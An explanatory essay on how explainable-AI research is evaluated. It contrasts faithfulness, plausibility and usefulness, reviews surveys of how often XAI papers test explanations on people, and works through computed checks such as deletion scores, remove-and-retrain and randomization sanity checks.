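# Why research on AI explanations tests correctness more than usefulness

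## Two different questions to ask of an AI explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that builds methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. These methods are needed because modern systems learn from millions of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote and can point to. They store what they learned in a mass of numbers, or in hundreds of small decision trees that vote, and nobody can read a reason from either. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, has made XAI a major focus since 2016. *Explainability won't save AI*, an article from the US think tank Brookings, describes the field's usual aim as techniques that let human users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage AI". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation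 as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". It treats "interpretability" as another name for the same field, as many researchers do.

Some systems work well without explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the examples of postal-code sorters and ad servers, where mistakes have minor consequences or people trust the system after long use. They say explanations are needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For instance, a bank can measure how often a credit model is right, but it cannot list in advance every way the model might discriminate, so it has a motive to examine the model's reasons.

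### The fraud analyst's list

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large online merchant checks for fraud. A model gives every card payment a risk score from 0 to 1000. The system approves payments that score under 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3%. Payments in between go to a human analyst, who sees the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the device and the history of the card. The analyst then approves the payment, rejects it or passes it to a senior colleague, who is more likely to get it right but takes longer and costs more. The analyst may also see an explanation below the payment details, a short list of the features that pushed the score up or down.

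A list of this kind, called a feature attribution, gives each input feature, such as a word, a pixel or a shipping address, a number for its influence on the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. As *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020) explains, SHAP compares the model's prediction with and without a given feature, repeats the comparison for every possible set of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences.

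Suppose, in a made-up case with two features, that the average payment scores 300 and the one on the analyst's screen scores 560, because its shipping address differs from the billing address and the buyer is using a new device. With the address mismatch alone the score would be 420, and with the new device alone it would be 340. The mismatch therefore adds 120 to an average payment, but 220 to one that already has the new device. SHAP assigns the mismatch the average of these, 170. The new device gets the average of 40 and 140, which is 90. The two credits sum to 260, the gap between this payment and the average one, and the analyst sees "address mismatch +170, new device +90". With thirty features there are over a billion sets of features to compare, so practical versions of SHAP use approximations, which can be wrong about what the model did.

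Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, gives a small change in the facts that would have led to a different outcome. For example, if the addresses had matched, the payment would have scored 340 and gone straight through. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions. A concept-based explanation measures how much an idea that people recognise, such as stripes, counts towards an output, such as the label "zebra". The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) does this by locating the idea in the network's internal activity.

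### Faithful, plausible or useful

The analyst's list may be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible when people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce convincing reasons for a fraud score, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to what the scoring model did.

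The analyst can't tell whether the list is faithful by looking at it. Suppose it puts the buyer's browser version at the top, and the analyst finds this odd. The model may depend on browser version because of some accident in its training data, in which case the list is accurate and the model is at fault. Or the model may be sound and the explanation method may have misreported it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) illustrate this ambiguity in *Unifying VXAI* with heatmaps laid over photographs, and point out that it also affects explanations that look fine. A sensible-looking heatmap may mean that the model and the explanation are both sound, or that both have failed. Nauta and colleagues describe an example from earlier research in which heatmaps meant to explain an image classifier closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without access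 to the classifier.

A test that rewards agreement with people's expectations can therefore penalize accurate explanations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) raises this objection to a whole family of scores, because a faithful explanation of a model that works in a strange way will look strange and score poorly. Jacovi and Goldberg are more worried about the opposite error. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that the fluent reasons language models write on request can persuade readers while missing the computations that influenced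 the output.

Even a faithful list may not help the analyst make better decisions. In the made-up case above, 100 of the 260 points appear only when the mismatch and the new device occur together, and SHAP splits them evenly between the two. If the analyst phones the customer and clears up the address, that removes 220 points of risk, though the list shows 170 for the mismatch. The list is correct by SHAP's definition, but it doesn't show how much the risk would fall if one warning sign were cleared up, which is what the analyst wants to know. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, make the general point that an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to give any insight. The analyst may also have already spotted both warning signs in the payment details, in which case reading the list only takes up time. Jesus,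 Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, argue that high fidelity, their word for faithfulness, is a poor guide to how much an explanation helps in a particular application. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three popular attribution methods with professional fraud analysts and found no evidence that the explanations added anything.

An unfaithful explanation can still help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and their performance improves, although none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning. A fraud panel could work the same way, by listing plausible features beside accurate scores and nonsensical ones beside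 inaccurate scores.

Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that faithfulness is necessary in most cases, which is probably fair, though it seems to conflict with this example. Jacovi and Goldberg are right that better decisions do not logically require a faithful explanation. But the benefit in their example depends on a correlation that nobody using the system knows about, and that could vanish the next time the merchant retrains its model. Some users, such as auditors, also have the task of finding out why the model did what it did, and an unfaithful explanation cannot help them with that.

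### Correctness checks and effectiveness checks

*Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner, 2025), a policy report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws a broader distinction. It reviews papers on recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, and sorts their tests into two kinds. Evaluations of system correctness test whether researchers built the explainable system to their own specifications. Evaluations of system effectiveness test whether the system works as intended in the real world. In CSET's view, both serve important but distinct purposes.

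"Correctness" in this sense is wider than faithfulness. A specification for the fraud panel might require the list to reflect what drove the score, name no more than five features, appear within a second and stay much the same for two nearly identical payments. A panel could meet the last three requirements and still be unfaithful to the model. Other researchers, including Nauta and colleagues, use "correctness" to mean faithfulness alone, which causes some confusion.

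Doshi-Velez and Kim had already sorted tests in another way, by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded tests, the most demanding kind, have domain experts carry out the real task or a shortened version of it. Human-grounded tests give lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, which makes participants cheaper and easier to find. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. A computer calculates some formal property, such as the number of features in the list, and researchers use it as a stand-in for the quality of the explanation.

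| Test of the fraud analyst's list | Who takes part | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-listed features and see whether the score changes | Nobody | Correctness (faithfulness) |
| Count the features, or compare the lists for two near-identical payments | Nobody | Correctness (other specifications) |
| Compare the list with features that an expert marked as suspicious | Nobody, once the expert has marked them | Plausibility |
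| Ask which of two lists looks better | Lay people | Plausibility |
| Ask people to work out the model's output from the list | Lay people, simplified task | Effectiveness, through a stand-in task |
| Compare losses from wrong decisions with and without the list | Fraud analysts, real task | Effectiveness |

Plausibility is easy to mistake for correctness or usefulness, depending on how researchers measure it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that they often measure it by how closely a model's highlights resemble highlights that people made. A computer can calculate that overlap, so the result looks like a technical score for correctness. Researchers can also ask people directly what they think of an explanation, which looks like a user study. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of human-grounded evaluation asks people to choose the better of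 two explanations, and they describe it as a basic, quantified check of face validity. A paper can therefore report an experiment with human participants without any evidence that the explanation helped anyone do anything.

Forward simulation, the test in which people work out the model's output, is harder to classify. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the ways researchers have tried to measure faithfulness, while Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, use it to measure human understanding. It shows whether a person has grasped something about how the model behaves, which no computed score can show. But Amarasinghe and colleagues object that hardly anyone has to predict a model's output as part of a job, and the fraud analyst does not, since the score is already on the screen. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) express this worry in the title of their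 paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Forward simulation probably belongs with the tests of effectiveness, but it is weak evidence.

### A field about people that seldom tests on people

XAI researchers say their purpose is to help people understand AI, but most of their tests involve no people. The review by Nauta and colleagues estimated that one in five papers test on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes a study that estimated fewer than one in a hundred do. Hosea Siu, a co-author of that study, says that if a designer means a real person to understand and trust something, "you ought to test whether it'll work as you intend with that person."

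There are reasonable arguments for leaving people out of some tests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept computed scores, especially when earlier experiments with people have validated that type of explanation. They also allow them when a method is still immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A computed score can be enough for a paper that claims a more faithful attribution method, but a paper that claims to help fraud analysts also needs an experiment with people.

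Researchers routinely use the computed score as evidence for both claims. Baer and colleagues describe the reasoning that an explanation that reflects the model more accurately should help its reader understand the model better, so a higher score should mean a better explanation. They find a large literature on how accurately explanations reflect models, but very little on whether greater accuracy improves readers' understanding.

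## How large the imbalance is, and how well it has been measured

Most estimates of the share of XAI papers that test their explanations on people range from under 1% to about 20%. One small sample gives 32%, and a review of cancer imaging research that counts experts' opinions of explanations gives between 28% and 48%. Much of the spread comes from where researchers looked for papers and what they counted as a test. Most counts treat all "user studies" alike, whether three colleagues rate a heatmap as clear or fifty fraud analysts work through real payments with and without it.

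### The earliest samples

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, describe two early attempts to measure the imbalance. In 2017 Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg reviewed 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI at a large AI conference, in what they called a "light scan of the literature". Four of the papers cited relevant social science, one built its model on that research, and none included empirical testing. In 2021 Lindsay Wells and Tomasz Bednarz reviewed 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and found no user testing in 17 of them. The other eight make up 32% of the sample, but with only 25 papers, the true share with user testing could plausibly be between about 17% and 52%.

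Other early reviewers asked whether papers contained any evaluation, with or without people. Nauta and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which only 5% of papers evaluated their method and quantified the result. They also cite a review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, of which 21% went beyond toy examples. The typical XAI paper at that time presented a method and a few pictures of its output, so there was little testing of either correctness or usefulness to compare.

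### Machine-learning conferences

Nauta and colleagues then made a much larger count. They collected 606 papers from twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and analysed the 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of those, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked sensible, while 58% reported a quantitative evaluation and 22% ran a user study, with some papers doing both. Only 23% of the papers with a user study recruited domain experts. That is about 16 papers, or 5% of the 312.

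Over those years, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Most of the added tests were therefore ones that a computer could run.

Not all of those computed tests measured faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues sorted them under twelve properties. Authors most often measured coherence, which is agreement with what people already know or expect, and output-completeness, which is how fully the explanation accounts for the model's output. Faithfulness came next. In 73 papers the authors measured only one property, often coherence. A coherence score measures plausibility, so part of the 58% tested neither faithfulness nor usefulness.

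Moshkovitz and colleagues made a more recent count, of papers from 2023 and 2024 at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched abstracts for four keywords, such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models. Gemini also answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 17% proposed a new evaluation metric, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to run a user study. The pattern was similar at all three conferences, with the share claiming faithfulness tests ranging from 49% to 63% and the share claiming user studies from 9% to 11%.

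Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the language model what papers claim, and did not ask it to judge whether a method or test was any good. The 56% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share with sound faithfulness tests than as an estimate of that share, and the 11% has the same limitation.

The accuracy of the language model is a harder problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked it by answering 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question by hand, and they agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The 25 pairs were also spread over 20 questions, little more than one check per question, so the error rate for the question about user studies is unknown. This matters because user studies are rare. If the model wrongly answered yes for 12% of papers without a user study, it would report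 a higher share of papers with user studies than Moshkovitz and colleagues found, even if no paper had one.

The errors are probably modest, because it is usually fairly clear whether a paper reports an experiment with people. A reader is more likely to disagree with the model over a vague question, such as whether a paper shows a "concrete downstream impact". Human reviewers in the earlier count also found user studies in a minority of papers. Still, the 11% figure is best read as roughly one in ten.

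The drop from 22% to 11% does not show that user testing has halved, because the two reviews counted different papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, while Moshkovitz and colleagues counted all papers about explainability. This explains a little of the gap. Even if every user study in the newer sample belonged to a method paper, the share among method papers would be about 14%. The choice of conferences probably explains more. As a check, Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to 79 papers from CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, and 108 from ACL 2025, a language-processing conference. User studies appeared in 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the main trends as similar across venues, which is true of faithfulness tests, at 62% and 55%, but the share with user studies is nearly double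 the 11% in their main sample. The twelve conferences in Nauta and colleagues' review also covered more than machine learning proper, and included ACL.

Neither count includes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. Their 11% covers what machine-learning researchers publish for one another, and the figure for all of XAI is very likely higher.

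### The search behind "fewer than 1%"

Suh and colleagues tried to cover the whole of XAI. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers that also covers preprints. The search matched titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" beside "AI" or "machine learning". It excluded review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English, and returned 18,254 papers.

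They then narrowed the set to papers whose title or abstract also contained a word for a person, such as "human" or "end-user", closely followed by a word for a test, such as "experiment", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers. Three people with a background in XAI scored each one. They set aside 16 as off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives the 0.7% in the headline.

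Suh and colleagues scored 253 papers, and the weakness of the calculation is that it assumes none of the other 18,001 contained a test on people. The search terms omit "study", so an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants" matches only if it also uses one of the listed phrases. The search also misses an abstract that says "twelve radiologists read the scans with and without heatmaps", and a paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. If one in twenty of the 18,001 papers contained a user study, the share for the whole set would be about 6%, eight times the published figure.

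Other reviewers have found far more than 128 such papers. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) covers 607 XAI papers that feature user studies, though Pičulin and colleagues judge most of those studies to be poor. If all 607 belonged to the same body of 18,254 papers, the share would be 3.3%, assuming the review missed none. Reviews of single applications have also found many. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) covers 124 papers with user studies on recommendation systems alone, published between 2017 and 2022. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 studies in which experts or users assessed the explanations of models that read cancer scans. These two areas overlap little, if at all, and their combined total of 228 papers is 100 more than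 Suh and colleagues found across every field in a decade.

These larger numbers can't simply replace the 128 in the calculation. A paper on "explainable recommendation" may never use the word "explainable" beside "AI", in which case it is missing from the 18,254 as well. It is also unclear which systems the subject covers. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) argues that reviewers have overlooked the explanations in older systems, such as search engines and phishing warnings, which researchers also test on users. The larger numbers do show that the search missed many tests on people. The true share across all of XAI is unknown, but it is at least 0.7%.

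The 18,254 may also include many papers that don't need a user study. A search for "transparent AI" will pick up essays on law and ethics, and a search for "interpretable machine learning" will pick up papers by chemists and geologists who used an attribution method to study their own data. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that explanations used for scientific discovery may not need broad testing on people, since experts can check the discovered principle directly. They believe such papers are a small minority, but they did not count them. When they reduced the total by about 6%, the rate of off-topic papers among the 253, the result was still around 0.7%. But that rate comes from papers that mention testing on people, and the remaining papers may well include a larger share that are off-topic.

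Suh and colleagues anticipate some of this, pointing out that even if their search undercounted by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have been tested on people. That is a fair defence of their general complaint, but a weaker one of their statement that the field is "nearly entirely devoid of empirical evidence about its central claims". A factor of ten may also be too small an allowance. If the shares that Nauta and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues found at conferences applied to XAI as a whole, the search would have undercounted by a factor of 15 to 30.

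A better-grounded result from the same study has had less attention. Suh and colleagues did examine the 237 papers, and 46% of them had not tested their method on people even though the abstract contained a phrase like "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others compared its output with labels people had made earlier. Only 11 of the 253 papers cited the 2017 critique by Miller and colleagues, and five of those had no human evaluation either. The 46% overstates how many papers promised a test on people and did not run one, because "human feedback" can also mean a kind of training data, and Suh and colleagues gave a zero to papers that had used people's judgements only to train a system.

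### Recommendation systems

CSET reviewed only recommendation systems because these often come with explanations, such as a note that a film resembles one the viewer liked. It relied on published research because AI developers do not always release data on their own tests. Every count here likewise covers only published research. Companies need not publish the tests of explanations they run on their own customers, so the balance of testing in industry could be quite different.

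Werner (2025) reports CSET's percentages in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, a news article for the AI-auditing firm BABL AI. Researchers used case studies in 88% of the papers and comparative evaluations in 63%. Werner describes both as mainly checking whether a system functions as designed. They used surveys in 19% of the papers and operational evaluations in 4%, which Werner describes as measuring how well explanations help users make decisions. The article gives no figure for parameter tuning, CSET's fifth category, and no sample size, so the 4% could be a handful of papers.

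The percentages add up to more than 100 because researchers combine approaches, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"*. Between 19% and 23% of the papers contained a survey, an operational evaluation, or both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Nauta and colleagues found a similar share, 22%, with user studies among papers at computer-science conferences, though they used a different sample and different categories.

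Werner's description of the surveys is probably too generous. Wardatzky and colleagues categorized the effects that researchers measure in this area, which include trust, satisfaction and persuasiveness as well as effectiveness, or whether the explanation helps people choose well. They mention one experiment that successfully used explanations matched to people's personalities to interest them in films they had not been motivated to watch. An explanation can do well on such a test by serving the company that wants the film watched, whether or not the viewer is glad afterwards. So the share of recommendation papers that test for better decisions must be below 23%, and may be nearer the 4% with operational evaluations.

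Wardatzky and colleagues reviewed 124 papers from the same application, but they included a paper only if it had a user study and had tested the results for statistical significance. Their collection therefore cannot show how common user studies are, and it does not contradict CSET. If 19% of papers on explained recommendations had a user study, 124 such papers would imply a literature of about 650 papers over six years, which is believable. Similarly, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) found 97 core papers with human-based evaluation of explanations over five years, in recommendation and other areas, and still concluded that user evaluations were "rather sparse".

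### Cancer imaging

The pattern is different in medicine. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied XAI to radiological scans of cancer. Of these, 178 (48%) reported no validation of the explanations. Among the other 193, asking people was by far the most common approach. Experts or users were the basis for validation in 104 studies, and 74 combined several methods, usually expert opinion with something else. Only ten relied on quantitative metrics, and eight compared the explanations with established clinical knowledge. A few studies are counted in more than one category.

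Among XAI papers of this kind, those that relied on experts or users outnumbered those that relied on metrics by ten to one. The complaint that researchers neglect human judgement in favour of computed scores therefore does not apply to them. Even the papers that relied on metrics are doubtful as checks on correctness, because their metrics mostly measured how good the model's predictions were, not how good the explanations were.

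But most of the experts were testing plausibility rather than usefulness. According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, researchers used interviews, surveys and usability tests to test whether an explanation was understandable and agreed with clinicians' reasoning. A radiologist who says that a heatmap over a tumour makes sense has confirmed only that it is plausible. If the radiologist would have seen the tumour anyway, the heatmap may not improve the diagnosis. Fotopoulos and colleagues also note that these expert assessments generally came without more rigorous tests of fidelity. On this evidence, cancer imaging has many plausibility checks but few good checks of correctness or effectiveness.

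Practice also varies within the specialty by type of scan. Researchers reported some validation of the explanations in 77% of mammography studies and 72% of ultrasound studies, but in only 45% of CT studies and 43% of MRI studies. With this much variation, a single percentage for all of XAI will not be very informative.

The contrast with other reviews comes partly from different counting rules. Fotopoulos and colleagues counted assessments as validation of XAI even when the original authors had not labelled them that way. Suh and colleagues counted a paper only if its abstract used the right words and human subjects had tested the method. A study in which two radiologists looked over some heatmaps could easily count as validated in the first review and never appear in the second.

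### The claim that the counts support

| Count | Papers | Tests involving people | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 workshop papers, 2017 | None | None |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% | Not counted here |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | 22% user studies, 5% with domain experts | 58% quantitative, 33% anecdotes only |
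| CSET, as reported by Werner | Recommendation systems | 19% surveys, 4% operational evaluations | 88% case studies, 63% comparative evaluations |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 found by keyword | 0.7%, a floor | Not counted |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 11% user studies | 56% claim faithfulness tests |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, extra check | 187 from CVPR and ACL | 19% and 20% user studies | 62% and 55% claim faithfulness tests |
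| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging | 28% experts or users, 20% mixed methods | 3% quantitative metrics, 48% no validation |

The popular version of the claim, that fewer than 1% of XAI papers include tests on people, is unreliable because it rests on a keyword search that could not have found most of those tests.

A more modest version of the claim holds for machine-learning and neighbouring conferences. Between a tenth and a fifth of XAI papers there include a user study, while over half include a quantitative evaluation or claim a faithfulness test. Computed tests are therefore somewhere between two and a half and five times as common as user studies. Two teams found this for different years, one using human reviewers and the other a language model, and the language-model count gave similar results at five conferences. Only a large and consistent error would reverse the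 finding. The claim doesn't extend to XAI in general, given the figures for cancer imaging and the lack of a comparable count for human-computer interaction. CSET says more work is needed before applying its results to other areas of research.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also report evidence against the claim. They asked whether papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact through experiments, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or spotting spurious correlations. The language model classified 76% of the papers as making this claim, compared with 56% for faithfulness. If that is right, most authors do try to show that their explanations are useful. Since no more than 11% of the papers had a user study, at least 65% claimed an impact without one.

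Some of those papers may not have needed a user study. An explanation has been useful to its intended user if it leads a developer to discover that a classifier recognises a disease by the hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. If the aim is a more accurate model, a researcher can measure the accuracy. But in demonstrations like these, the person using the explanation is often the inventor of the method, who knows it well and can choose which success to report. Such a demonstration shows that the explanation can be useful in at least one case, but not that another developer would find the fault faster with it than by looking through the model's mistakes, or that it would help doctors, judges or fraud analysts. The 76% also comes from a language model's answers to the vaguest of the questions discussed here, and nobody has separately checked the model's accuracy on that question.

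The evidence most consistently supports the narrowest version of the claim, that XAI researchers seldom publish tests of whether an explanation helps its intended users with a real task. Nauta and colleagues found user studies with domain experts in 5% of papers, and CSET found operational evaluations in 4%. These categories differ, because intended users are not always experts (a film recommendation, for example, is meant for ordinary viewers), and both figures rest on small numbers of papers. Neither is a direct count of effectiveness checks, because an expert in a user study may only have been asked for an opinion. A proper count would record, for each paper, whom the explanation was meant to help, whether those people took part, and whether they did the task better with it than without it.

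## How a correctness check works and why it is cheap

A researcher can run a correctness check alone, with a computer and some public data. Many such checks exist, but the field has no standard set. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use computed metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The main ways of checking a feature attribution fall into four families: deleting features, retraining the model without them, comparing the explanation with a region already known to matter, and scrambling the model.

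### Deletion and insertion

Removing an important feature should change a model's output more than removing an unimportant one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) based two scores, deletion and insertion, on this idea in *RISE*.

A deletion test needs a trained model, an input such as a photograph, and an explanation that ranks the input's features. A program removes the features one at a time or in batches, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each step. Each output is divided by the starting output and plotted against the fraction of features removed, from 0 to 1. The deletion score is the area under this curve. A good ranking makes the output drop early, so a lower score is better.

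For example, a model might compute f = 3a + 2b + c + 0d. When all four inputs equal 1, the output is 6. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (correct) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| b, a, c, d (one swap) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| d, c, b, a (reversed) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.71 |

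For the correct order, dividing by 6 gives 1, 0.5, 0.17, 0 and 0. Each removal takes up a quarter of the horizontal axis, and the average heights over the four quarters are 0.75, 0.33, 0.08 and 0. The mean of these heights is about 0.29, compared with an average of 0.5 for random orders.

No order can score lower than 0.29 on this model. On a real network nobody knows the lowest possible score, so a deletion score is hard to interpret without another method's score to compare it with. The score also doesn't depend on the sizes of the attributions. An explanation that assigns 300 to a, 2 to b and 1 to c still scores 0.29, although it is badly wrong about how much a matters.

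Insertion instead starts from an empty or blurred input and adds features back, most important first, so a larger area is better. In the example, the correct order gives 0, 3, 5, 6, 6 and a score of 0.71, which is 1 minus the deletion score. This relationship always holds when each feature adds a fixed amount, but the two scores can disagree when features interact, as they do in most networks.

Both scores depend on how the program removes part of the input. Setting d to 0 in a sum is harmless, but a photograph can't have missing pixels, so the program has to fill the removed area with black, grey, noise or a blur. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may classify an oval patch revealed on a plain background as a balloon. To reduce this problem, they started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small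 blurred patches from their surroundings.

A model may also fail on a painted-over photograph simply because it never saw one in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by removing a random 90% of the pixels from the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A network that had classified 76.68% of the intact pictures correctly fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on the depleted pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived, and the drop came mainly from the unfamiliar look of the images. Some researchers reduce this problem by removing fewer pixels. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) masks at most 15%.

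### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy, in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an explanation for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues did this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time. If an explanation method is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should make accuracy fall sharply, or at least further than removing pixels at random. The basic methods they tested, including two popular ones called Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did not reduce accuracy more than random removal did.

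Retraining introduces a different problem, because the new network is not the one the explanation described. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model used only one of them. The explanation correctly names that feature and the tester removes it, but the new network learns to use the other and stays accurate, so a correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that testing at several levels of removal should reveal it, since accuracy will drop suddenly once both features are gone.

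*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a more worrying fault. Song and colleagues blurred finished heatmaps with a standard filter that had no access to the model or the photograph, so the blurring could not add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to fix some of ROAR's problems. This seems to happen because pixels are removed in solid patches when the map is blurred, which destroys more of the picture than removing scattered dots. In photographs of birds with half the area removed, retrained accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, although neither pattern has anything to do with the model.

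### Overlap with a known region

Overlap tests need a heatmap and a marked region that the model ought to be using, usually a box or outline people have drawn around an object. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its hottest point falls inside the region, and the method's score is its percentage of hits. *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (2020) uses both the pointing game and a stricter measure, intersection over union, which divides the area the heatmap and region share by the area they cover between them. If a heatmap highlights 40 squares of a grid, the region covers 50 and they share 30, the score is 30 divided by 60, or 0.5. Higher is better on both measures.

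These scores are easy to calculate and require few settings, but when people draw the regions, the scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness. In Petsiuk and colleagues' example, a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A heatmap that correctly highlights the road gets a lower score because the box is drawn around the car.

Researchers can avoid human judgement by making artificial data in which only one planted feature separates the classes. They usually assume that an accurate model must have found that feature, but Baer and colleagues point out that high accuracy does not guarantee this. Artificial tasks may also be too simple to be informative. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues generated images by rule so that they would know the true heatmaps. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not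 carry over to more complex ones.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more modest requirement, that an explanation should at least depend on what the model has learned. Their test uses a trained network, an explanation method and some images. Researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and produce a new heatmap at each stage. A computer measures how similar the new heatmaps are to the original, for instance by comparing how they rank the pixels. The method passes if the similarity is low. A second version compares the original heatmaps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. If a CT scan's heatmap looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

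Grad-CAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random. The result was valuable because those maps look sharp and convincing.

Passing this check proves little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that heatmaps of pure random noise do extremely well, because two unrelated patterns of noise have almost nothing in common. They also question whether failing always means a method is flawed. If the untouched early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can, so an accurate heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after the later layers are scrambled. Some similarity between the two heatmaps is therefore correct, and a method can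 reduce it further only by becoming less faithful.

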